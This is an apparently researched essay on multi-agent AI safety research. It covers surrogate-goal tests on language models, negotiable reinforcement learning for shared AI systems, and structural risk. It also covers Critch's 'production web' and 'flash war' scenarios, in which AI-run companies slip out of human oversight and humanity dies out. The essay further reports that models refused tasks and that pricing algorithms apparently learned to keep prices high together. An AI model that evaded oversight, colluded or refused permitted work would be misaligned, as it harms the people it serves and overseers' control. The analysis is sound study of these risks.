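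The researchers first had to change the models' ordinary behaviour, so they wrote detailed instructions about which threats to take seriously. Some models seemed never to give in to threats, so they would have treated real and surrogate threats alike even without a surrogate goal. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones.

The researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario to estimate how often a model gave in. For each scenario, they subtracted the rate for the real threat without the new method from the rate for the surrogate threat with it, then averaged the squared differences across scenarios. Random variation makes this average too high. For example, two models that both give in exactly half the time would have an average squared difference of about 0.025 with 20 samples each. The researchers subtracted an estimate of this error, so some of their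 results were slightly negative. A true value of 0.001 would correspond to a difference of about 3 percentage points.

Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, with the three-step method close behind and the simple prompt much worse. This order held for all the models tested, which included OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. But GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so its three-step results were valid for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

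Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to real threats almost unchanged and generally did not make models more likely to give in to pointless ones. The simple prompt did badly on real threats and had inconsistent effects on pointless ones.

To look for other side effects, the researchers wrote 1,216 scenarios in which someone could prevent money from burning but nobody was threatening to burn it. A well-designed surrogate goal should not change how a model acts in these scenarios. The table lists the approximate change in how often models tried to save the money.

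| Method | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|
| Three steps | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Just over 5% |
| Fine-tuning, combined with the simple prompt | About 9% |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | Over 10% |

Oesterheld and colleagues thought a change above 10% would be unacceptable in most circumstances. The three-step method has an advantage here because a model that detects no surrogate threat answers the original question.

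Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on scores in standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The simple prompt greatly lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores, apparently because the model refused more questions, but did not lower GPT-4's. The simple prompt also lowered a few models' scores on a test of truthfulness. None of the methods changed the models' answers much on a test of 197 statements about goals and attitudes, although the simple prompt made GPT-4 refuse far more often.

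These results favour the three-step method overall, but the evidence on fine-tuning is dated. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024, when it was already old and weaker than GPT-4. They used 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. Training GPT-3.5 on its own responses worked better than training it on GPT-4's, but this may not hold for newer models.

The scenarios were also simple. Each surrogate threat corresponded to an obvious real one, and the model could only give in or refuse. A real company might respond to negative advertising with a campaign of its own, but the equivalent response to burning money is unclear. Threats that affect third parties create a similar problem, because burning money might not affect them.

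The experiments also included no threatener who could choose between the two threats. Squared differences penalize giving in too often and giving in too rarely equally, although a threatener would not see them as equally bad. In the advertising example, if the agent gave in to the surrogate threat 3 percentage points less often than to the real one, the rival would gain 101 instead of 110 and go back to threatening to advertise. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future tests could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

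## One AI system serving several principals

Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements are meant for principals who each have their own AI system. If the principals shared one system instead, they would have to agree on how much it should favour each of them. Andrew Critch, who had studied FairBots with limited proof searches while at MIRI, began publishing on this problem in 2017.

### From reading source code to sharing a system

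Critch joined MIRI in 2015, after earning a doctorate in mathematics and working as an algorithmic stock trader. In 2017 he moved to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a group at the University of California, Berkeley, founded by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He worked there full-time until 2021, and about one day a week from 2022 while he ran a start-up.

His work on shared systems began before he left MIRI. MIRI announced the first paper on 25 January 2017 and described him as a research fellow. The paper's May 2017 version lists both employers.

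In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) imagined two nations that could either build one very powerful AI together or race to build one each. He hoped that easier negotiations over a joint system would make a race less likely. Tomasik described the same problem, but Critch's remedy was more technical. In the earlier arms-race example, two hasty countries each had an expected utility of 30. If they instead built one AI with a 90% chance of staying under control, and it gave each country half of what it wanted, each would have an expected utility of 0.9 × 50 = 45.

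MIRI added that two groups' values differ from each other far less than either group's values differ from the goals of a misaligned superintelligence. A country that believed this would value a controlled AI highly even if its rival built it, which in the arms-race example is enough to make being careful the better choice.

After moving from MIRI to Berkeley, Critch continued to study programs that read each other's code, including DupocBot and CupodBot. He also listed an old MIRI concern as an open problem for shared systems. His model treats the machine as fully separate from its environment, but someone might copy or simulate a real machine. Negotiators who overlooked this could give their system a policy that leaves it open to extortion.

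### Harsanyi's theorem

A policy is a rule that determines what a system does after each possible series of observations. It is Pareto optimal if no other policy is a Pareto improvement on it. Suppose that the principals all maximise expected utility and agree on how likely each outcome is under each policy. By John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, a system can then serve them by maximising a single weighted sum of their utilities,

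*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂,

where the weights are fixed and not negative. Harsanyi assumed that the joint decision-maker also satisfies the expected-utility axioms and respects any preference that all the principals share.

For example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. If the robot gives Alice a weight of *w* and Bob 1 − *w*, the weighted sum of their utilities is 30*w* when Alice gets everything, 20 when they share and 30(1 − *w*) when Bob gets everything. The robot therefore splits the cake if *w* is between 1/3 and 2/3.

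A graph helps explain why a weighted sum is enough. Each policy is a point, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. The robot can choose between policies at random before it starts, so the points it can reach form a shape with no dents. Every point on the upper-right edge of such a shape is the furthest in some direction, and the weights describe that direction.

The principals still have to bargain over the weights. Critch pointed out that a policy that serves Alice and ignores Bob can be Pareto optimal, but no nation would agree to be ignored like this. Weights can also fail to identify a single deal. In Dai's example, two AIs want the same object, and equal weights score a coin toss for it the same as giving it to either AI. Critch suggested changing the utilities very slightly, so that the boundary of the set of achievable utilities curves and the intended deal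 scores highest.

### When the principals disagree about the facts

Now suppose Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. Neither cares about the colour, but they could tell the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 each would get by sharing.

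A robot with fixed weights cannot give both of them 27. The cake's colour does not affect its value to either of them, so it does not affect which division has the highest weighted sum. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove that any such robot is worse than the bet for at least one of the two, even if it uses the colour to break ties.

They also prove what a Pareto-optimal policy has to do in general. It must judge how good an action is for each principal by that principal's own beliefs. It must also shift weight towards the principal whose beliefs better predicted what the system has observed. If P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two principals' beliefs gave to those observations, given the system's actions, principal 1's new weight is

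*w*₁P₁ / (*w*₁P₁ + *w*₂P₂).

Suppose two principals start with equal weights, and their beliefs gave the observations probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. Multiplying each principal's weight by their probability gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.6, gives new weights of 0.75 and 0.25. A second round with the same probabilities would change the weights to 0.9 and 0.1.

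The same rule produces the bet on the cake. If the robot sees red, Alice's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Giving her the whole cake is then worth 0.9 × 30 = 27 in the weighted sum, compared with 20 for sharing. If Alice and Bob had each been only 60% sure, her weight would have risen to 0.6 and giving her the whole cake would have been worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, so the robot would have split it. With these utilities, a bet is worthwhile only if people are more than two-thirds sure.

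The proof uses an imaginary coin, weighted by *w*₁ and *w*₂, that picks either Alice or Bob. The world then works as that person believes, and only that person's utility counts. A policy's expected utility in this setup is the weighted sum of the utilities Alice and Bob each expect from it, so the policy that maximizes it is Pareto optimal for them. The robot never sees the coin, but its observations are evidence about how the coin landed, and applying Bayes' rule to them gives the formula above.

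The shared system is therefore still a utility maximiser, but in the problem it solves, being right about the facts counts as evidence of having the right values. Critch suggested that a person who weighed several outlooks in this way might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question.

When the principals have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are equal, so the weights stay fixed and Harsanyi's rule applies. If Harsanyi was also right that rational agents with the same evidence reach the same estimates, the weights would never change for rational principals who had shared everything they knew. Critch's theorem is for principals who know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob instead has information that Alice lacks, she might do better to give him some of her weight in exchange for it, but Critch left open how such a trade would work.

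### A test on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tried the rule in FrozenLake, a simulation in which an agent crosses a grid of ice to reach a goal. Principal 1 wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed every move would go as intended. Principal 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed each move had a 0.2 chance of sending it to the wrong square. The researchers computed an approximate policy in advance, using 331 sample beliefs.

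In the first run the ice was not slippery. The agent set off towards goal 2, but each successful move raised principal 1's weight relative to principal 2's, because principal 1 had given success a probability of 1 and principal 2 only 0.8. After eight successes in a row, this relative weight had grown by a factor of 1/0.8⁸, or about 6, and the agent turned towards goal 1.

In the second run the ice was slippery, and the agent slipped on its first move. Principal 1 had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. If principal 1 had allowed a 1% chance of a slip, the same accident would have reduced its relative weight by a factor of 20, and later successes could have restored some of it.

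The researchers also examined when the losing principal would be tempted to end the arrangement. From each position along the route, they ran 100 simulations that followed the loser's beliefs. In the first run, principal 2 would have expected a good result until the agent turned, and a much worse one after that. In the second, principal 1 would have lost hope at once.

These runs confirm that the program behaves as the theorem requires. They involved no people, so they cannot settle whether real principals would accept such a system.

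### A bet that may look unfair later

Once the robot has seen a red cake, Bob gets nothing. He agreed to the policy expecting 27 from it, but he would now prefer half the cake. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts depend on the principals being willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, and it gets worse with time. If each observation has probability 0.9 under Alice's beliefs and 0.3 under Bob's, five observations raise her weight from 0.5 to about 0.996. The system then gives Bob's wishes almost no weight, although they haven't changed and the observations may have had nothing to do with them. A nation in Bob's position would have a strong motive to sabotage the system or build its own.

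NeurIPS 2018 accepted the FrozenLake paper and published the reviews with it. One reviewer called the work "conceptually genius" but doubted that people would accept the policy. People often choose a fair outcome over a Pareto-optimal one that favours the other side. The reviewer also thought that principals might be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs precisely enough.

Principals might also lie about their beliefs. Critch listed this as an open problem, along with the temptation to exaggerate how well they would do without a deal. Another reviewer thought the rule removes the problem, because principals gain weight by supplying a model that predicts well. The cake example shows that this is not always true. Suppose Alice is 90% sure of red but tells the robot she is 50% sure, while Bob is honest and their starting weights stay equal.

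| Alice's report | If red | If green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sure of red (true) | Alice gets the cake | Bob gets the cake | 27 | 27 |
| 50% sure of red (false) | Alice gets the cake | They share | 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 | 0.9 × 20 = 18 |

Her false report still predicts red much better than Bob's belief does, so she wins the bet if the cake is red. If it is green, her weight falls only to about 0.36, which is enough for half the cake. Bob would have done better with a simple agreement to share. The reviewer's argument is stronger when there are many observations, since a false model will usually lose weight to an accurate one. But a shared system might make its most important decisions early, before it has many observations.

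### Four kinds of delegation

In 2020, Critch and David Krueger, a researcher at the Mila institute in Montreal, published *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which examines 29 research directions that might help to prevent human extinction from AI. The report describes the use of AI as delegation, in which people hand tasks over to AI systems, and classifies it by the number of people and systems. One of the four resulting arrangements is a single system shared by several people. The examples in the table are illustrations.

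| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| One human stakeholder | Single/single: a person directs an assistant | Single/multi: a company runs a fleet of delivery robots |
| Several human stakeholders | Multi/single: two nations share an AI | Multi/multi: rival firms' programs trade in one market |

An institution counts as one stakeholder if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it like a single person. Critch's negotiable systems are multi/single, meaning that several stakeholders share one AI system. The Prisoner's Dilemma between two people's programs is multi/multi, with more than one stakeholder and more than one system, so MIRI had been studying a very small case of that type since 2013.

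Using several AI systems instead of one creates problems even when one person owns them all. Critch and Krueger compare shutting down a group of AI systems to doctors taking sick leave. A hospital can manage without one doctor for a day, but not without all of them at once. Likewise, a shutdown procedure that is safe for each system on its own may be unsafe for the whole group.

### The case for preparing for many of each

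Critch and Krueger found that most technical work on catastrophic risks from AI had concentrated on single/single delegation. They thought this was understandable, because making one system do what one person wants is already difficult. But they expected any success to lead soon to the other types of delegation. Outsiders would demand a share of control over a powerful system, and its creators might disagree about how to use it. The creators could also sell copies for profit, and competitors would try to reproduce its capabilities.

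It is less clear that researchers need to prepare for this in advance, since people with good single/single systems might manage the rest through ordinary politics. Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol, which banned the production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage in 1973. As counterexamples, they give the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms made the stock market fall suddenly, and the First World War, in which generals had not adapted their tactics to machine guns and gas. They also ask what would happen if half of humanity could suddenly think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might speed up, but so might pollution and attempts to seize power.

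Critch and Krueger recommended working out multi/multi problems in technical detail before the world needs the answers. They presented this as a value judgement and did not try to predict which side would prove right. The recommendation is hard to fault as a precaution, because 14 years could be far too long to wait with a fast-moving technology. It supports having some people work on these problems, but it doesn't establish how many.

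They also argued that shared control could make AI safer. Suppose a risky project would bring one group a political gain worth 10 but expose that group and another to expected harm worth 6 each. The first group would go ahead alone, for a net gain of 4. A joint body that gave both groups equal weight would count a gain of 10 and harm of 12, and refuse. But the two groups might collude against everyone else, fall into groupthink or become so dependent on each other that if one failed, both would. Companies that share control of AI could also break antitrust law.

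Twelve of the 29 directions fall under single/single delegation and only four under multi/multi. Critch and Krueger declined to rank the directions and expected progress on delegation from one person to one system to help with the other types. One of the single/single directions concerns equilibria between agents that can read each other's source code, which is the topic closest to MIRI's early work. Counting research by category can therefore undercount work on interactions between agents.

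### Critch's ranking of research areas

That November Critch did publish a ranking, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch 2020). He gave existing fields scores out of ten, which he called entirely subjective. He scored how much contributing to each field would help to prevent extinction, how much a researcher with that aim would learn from it, and how neglected it was in 2015 and 2020 and would be in 2030. By neglect he meant a lack of technical progress, so a fashionable field could still score highly for neglect. The table shows two of the fields. One of them, out-of-distribution robustness, means making AI systems work well in situations unlike their training.

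| Field | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Agent foundations, MIRI's speciality, is the study of idealised agents. Critch thought it was well worth learning from but a fairly weak way to reduce the risk directly. He expected technical research to help mainly by preparing for rules that governments would later want, for example on fairness or accountability. Governments can hardly require companies to use a method until researchers have made some progress on it.

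He labelled both fields "zero/single", meaning no human stakeholder and one AI system. The label gives some support to the charge of neglect, because he had spent two years at MIRI working on cooperation between programs. But it is too narrow to describe the whole field, since FairBot and the reflective oracle are both about agents dealing with other agents.

### One agent that amounts to several

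Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher who had worked on reflective oracles, wrote in 2016 about agents that cannot remember what they have done. Critch and Krueger credit her with restating a 1997 result by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. Each time such an agent forgets, it can be treated as a new agent that has the same goals but does not know which of the agents it is. The best policy for the forgetful agent is then a Nash equilibrium among these agents.

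In the standard example, a driver passes two identical junctions and cannot remember at the second whether she has already passed the first. Turning off at the first is worth 0, turning off at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If she drives on with probability *p* at each junction, her expected utility is 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*², which is highest at *p* = 2/3.

We can now treat the driver at each junction as a separate player. She reaches the second junction two-thirds as often as the first, so a player who sees a junction thinks it is the first with probability 3/5 and the second with probability 2/5. Turning off is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Driving on is worth 1 at the second junction. At the first it is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2, because the player at the second junction turns off with probability 1/3. On average, driving on is also worth 3/5 ×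 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. Neither player can gain by changing strategy, so the best policy is an equilibrium.

Critch and Krueger saw a use for this kind of reasoning in AI systems that run as many copies. A program with the information that it is running on thousands of machines can evaluate what happens if every copy makes the same choice. But copies can also settle into an equilibrium that is worse for all of them, as Ann and Bob can when they both end up at the mediocre café, so even a lone maximiser with one set of goals can face a coordination problem.

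## Whether this research addressed structural risk

Structural risk comes from actors' incentives and environment, and can remain even if every system works as its designers intended. A harm that involves several agents can instead be the fault of one malicious or defective agent, in which case fixing that agent solves the problem.

### Accident, misuse and structure

Analysts used to divide AI risks mainly into misuse and accidents. Misuse is when someone uses AI unethically, for example to make fake videos for political disruption. An accident is when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories tend to focus on the last step before the harm. They proposed also looking at how a technology changes people's situation, and how that situation affects what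 people do with the technology.

Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which contributed to the outbreak and scale of the First World War. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

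A more recent example is the fatal crash of a self-driving Uber car in early 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators first blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad compared with its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressures.

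An analyst of misuse or accidents looks for one agent whose better behaviour would have made the harm much less likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

The categories overlap. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said that "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. The Uber crash does not fit that description, because the engineers were under pressure but also made a dangerous choice. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out that the term has vague boundaries if it covers risks with especially important structural causes.

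### Three tests

Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not write a checklist, but their article suggests three questions about any harm that researchers study:

- Does it involve more than one agent?
- Does it come from incentives or the environment more than from any agent's aims or errors?
- Would it persist if other agents took over the same positions?

Incentives and aims are hard to separate in game theory, because a payoff combines what the situation offers with how much the player wants it. In the table below, ordinary self-interest counts as part of the situation, while less common aims, such as spite, count as part of the agent.

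| Work | More than one agent? | From incentives or environment? | Would it persist with other agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program equilibrium | Yes: two people each submit a program | Yes: without shared code, each does better by defecting | Yes: other self-interested players would also defect |
| Bargaining rules | Yes: at least two parties divide a gain | Partly: parties gain by exaggerating, but honest disagreement about fairness also blocks deals | Partly: new parties could still gain by exaggerating, but might agree about fairness |
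| Tomasik's arms-race essay | Yes: countries compete to build AI | Yes: each has a reason to hurry even if it wants safe AI | Yes: new governments would have the same reason, unless they cared less about who won |
| The conflict agenda | Yes: rivals with powerful AI | Mostly: secrets and shifts in power can cause fights, but the Center on Long-Term Risk also studies spite | Mostly: new rivals would have secrets too, but might not be spiteful |
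| Surrogate goals | Yes: a threatener and a target | Mostly no: someone deliberately threatens harm, though the possible gain is an incentive | Partly: some new rivals would make the threat and others would not |
| Negotiable reinforcement learning | Yes: several principals share one AI | Partly: they have a reason to race, but their bets depend on their own beliefs | Partly: new principals could also be tempted to race, but might not disagree about the facts |

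Tomasik's essay fits best, although it came out six years before Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article and contains the least formal theory. Surrogate goals fit worst, partly because they are meant to leave the threatener's incentives roughly as they were, while a structural remedy would change them. Sharing source code does change the players' incentives.

### Few players and fixed goals

These tests are arguably too easy to pass. The Prisoner's Dilemma passes all three, yet it has only two players, four outcomes and no history. Models of bargaining between superintelligent maximisers leave out much of what people usually mean by structure.

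The models in this research typically have two or three players, each of whom can reason about the others individually. A company in a large market may have thousands of competitors and no way to make a deal with them all. The models also fix each player's goals at the start, but competition can change what an organisation aims for, or remove organisations whose goals make them less competitive.

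This research also mostly leaves out institutions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe expect countries to handle many structural problems at home through legislatures, agencies and courts, which set rules everyone knows about. In the bargaining models, promises usually either hold because code enforces them or do not hold at all.

Finally, the models start from given payoffs. The arms-race example, for instance, assumes that hurrying is advantageous, while the avalanche comparison raises the question of how hurrying became such an advantage. Some of the harms Zwetsloot and Dafoe list, such as monopolies and the loss of privacy, could also develop gradually without anyone making a threat or failing to reach a deal.

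### Why the line is not sharp

The objection is strong against bargaining rules and surrogate goals, but weaker against the conflict agenda, because private information and commitment problems are features of a situation. In Fearon's account, a declining state would face the same shift in power even if its leaders were wiser.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own example from nuclear strategy is similar. Deterrence depends on each state being able to retaliate after an attack. If AI made it easier to track hidden missiles and submarines, a state could fear losing its weapons and feel pressure to escalate first, even if its motives were purely defensive. This can happen between just two states with fixed goals, and Fearon's analysis of first-strike advantages already covers much of it.

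Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the First World War to illustrate structural causes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses it to illustrate a commitment problem, citing the hypothesis that Germany feared Russia's growing power and that Russia could not credibly promise restraint. A risk can therefore be structural even when it involves few players. The early research has a more serious gap in its treatment of markets, institutions and gradual change.

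### Processes that do not depend on particular agents

Critch turned to these subjects about four years after he left MIRI. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he described processes that tend to continue whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times without changing where the group ends up. It may be easier to keep one person away from the restaurant by persuading the whole group to go somewhere else than by persuading that person alone.

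His main example for AI is a story about a "production web":

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing firms use it to build software that advises managers.
2. Managers find that the software can do almost all of their work. Companies that make little use of it fall behind.
3. Highly automated companies in mining, construction and other industries begin to trade mostly with each other, until they need nothing from companies outside the web.
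4. One of them develops software that can improve the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these companies, who leave with generous payments.
5. The companies make deals too fast for banks, so they switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the records they would need to understand what is going on.
6. People get plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove harm in court. Even the companies' boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them.
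7. People eventually realise that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, but by then they depend on the companies and cannot stop them.
8. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out, and humans die out.

In one of Critch's variations, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate too and regulators demand more detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, so stricter countries relax their rules or decline. Every version ends the same way because competition keeps rewarding faster production. Critch calls this pressure a control loop, meaning feedback that keeps a process on course, and notes that Zwetsloot and Dafoe pay little attention to such loops.

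The story passes all three tests and includes the markets, institutions and gradual change that the bargaining models lack. But it is weak evidence for Critch's claim, because he wrote every version and their shared ending therefore illustrates the claim without testing it.

Critch also describes a "flash war" between two countries that deter each other with threats of total retaliation. A faulty detector reports an attack, and the retaliation kills everyone. This happens whether machines launch the weapons or people do so under orders to trust the detector. The policy of answering threats with threats is one cause of the war, though one could also call it an accident, because better detectors would make it less likely. He evidently did not think a process of this kind needs many players.

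He recommended that developers give each AI system a strong preference against pushing humans aside, and that societies reduce competitive pressure and find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other. He thought both remedies were valuable and arguably necessary.

### Whether aligning each system would be enough

Paul Christiano, who had worked with MIRI on robust cooperation and reflective oracles, doubted that the production web showed a problem separate from misalignment. In the discussion of Critch's post, he argued that the companies in the story seemed misaligned in the ordinary sense. If a company's AI really served its shareholders, it would work as hard to secure food and oxygen for them as it did to build factories. An aligned chief executive, human or artificial, would also warn the board about the likely outcome.

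Christiano agreed that competition would force companies to produce and invest a great deal, but he pointed out that this does not determine who benefits in the end. A company could invest as much as its rivals and still let its shareholders decide what to do with the proceeds. He asked Critch to identify the decision at which an aligned company would stop serving its owners.

Critch answered with a more detailed story, in which people can lose control without any system disobeying its owners. At first, a company's board meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them. The system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly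 because of antitrust law.

Another participant added that a company's aims can already differ from its shareholders' interests. For example, a company might raise its share price by polluting the place where its shareholders live. An AI that faithfully maximised the share price would then harm the people it was supposed to serve.

Much of the disagreement is about how much looking after people reduces efficiency in a competitive economy. Christiano thought preserving human values would reduce it very little, even over very long periods. Critch accepted this for the long run, but thought companies that ignored human values could gain a large advantage early on.

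They could both be right about the losses they had in mind, because giving people a small share of resources slows growth only slightly, while frequent human oversight could slow it a lot. Suppose a company that reinvests everything doubles in size each year. A company that first sets aside 1% of its resources for people each year would be about 90% as large after ten years, since 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.90. If a third company set nothing aside but its board meetings slowed its growth to 50% a year, it would be only about 6% as large as the first after ten years, since (1.5/2)¹⁰ is about 0.06.

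If AI systems were reliable enough to work without frequent oversight, Christiano's proposal would avoid most of this burden. Critch did not expect them to be that reliable. He pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, while 1 remains 1. The comparison is a useful warning, but it applies only if small errors accumulate uncorrected. So even on Critch's view, how well each system is aligned affects how dangerous the competition is.

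Critch agreed with Christiano that the story involves a bargaining failure, and said he should have made this clearer. The story is therefore closer to the earlier research than it first appears. The boards would all prefer to slow down together, but none wants to do so alone, as in Tomasik's arms race. Methods for verifying promises could help them, although most of the early work tested such methods only on two players.

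The two still disagreed about what to work on. Critch argued that large companies already have strong reasons to make AI systems do what their owners want, so an additional researcher could achieve more by working on cooperation. One participant replied that aligned AI systems could design the cooperative ones themselves. That may be true, but the automated companies in Critch's story could become impossible to control before anyone gave their systems that task.

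### A broader map of multi-agent risks

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* covers both the strategic problems of the early research and some of what that research left out. Clifton, Oesterheld and Conitzer are among its co-authors, and it draws on program equilibrium, bargaining solutions, commitment races and safe Pareto improvements. Hammond and colleagues discuss collusion more fully than the early research did, describing it as AI systems cooperating when people would prefer them to compete. They also discuss competition that selects for undesirable behaviour, errors that spread through networks, and feedback loops between systems that adapt to each other.

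One of their market examples is German petrol stations, many of which began to use adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017. One investigation found that adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. This strongly suggests that the algorithms learned to keep prices high together, which could happen even if no station owner intended it. There is less evidence from more advanced systems, and in March 2026 *How are AI agents used?* still described the structural risks of AI agents as mostly theoretical.

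Hammond and colleagues consider multi-agent risks "systematically underappreciated and understudied". They say this is partly because systems with many advanced agents are rare, and partly because many problems remain unsolved for even a single agent. Both reasons would apply whether or not researchers modelled AI as a utility maximiser.

Classifications now cover these risks explicitly, but still split them between categories. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists multi-agent risks separately from races between AI developers. Under that division, Tomasik's essay on the arms race would not count as work on multi-agent risk, even though it fits the three tests for structural risk better than most work on bargaining between AI systems.
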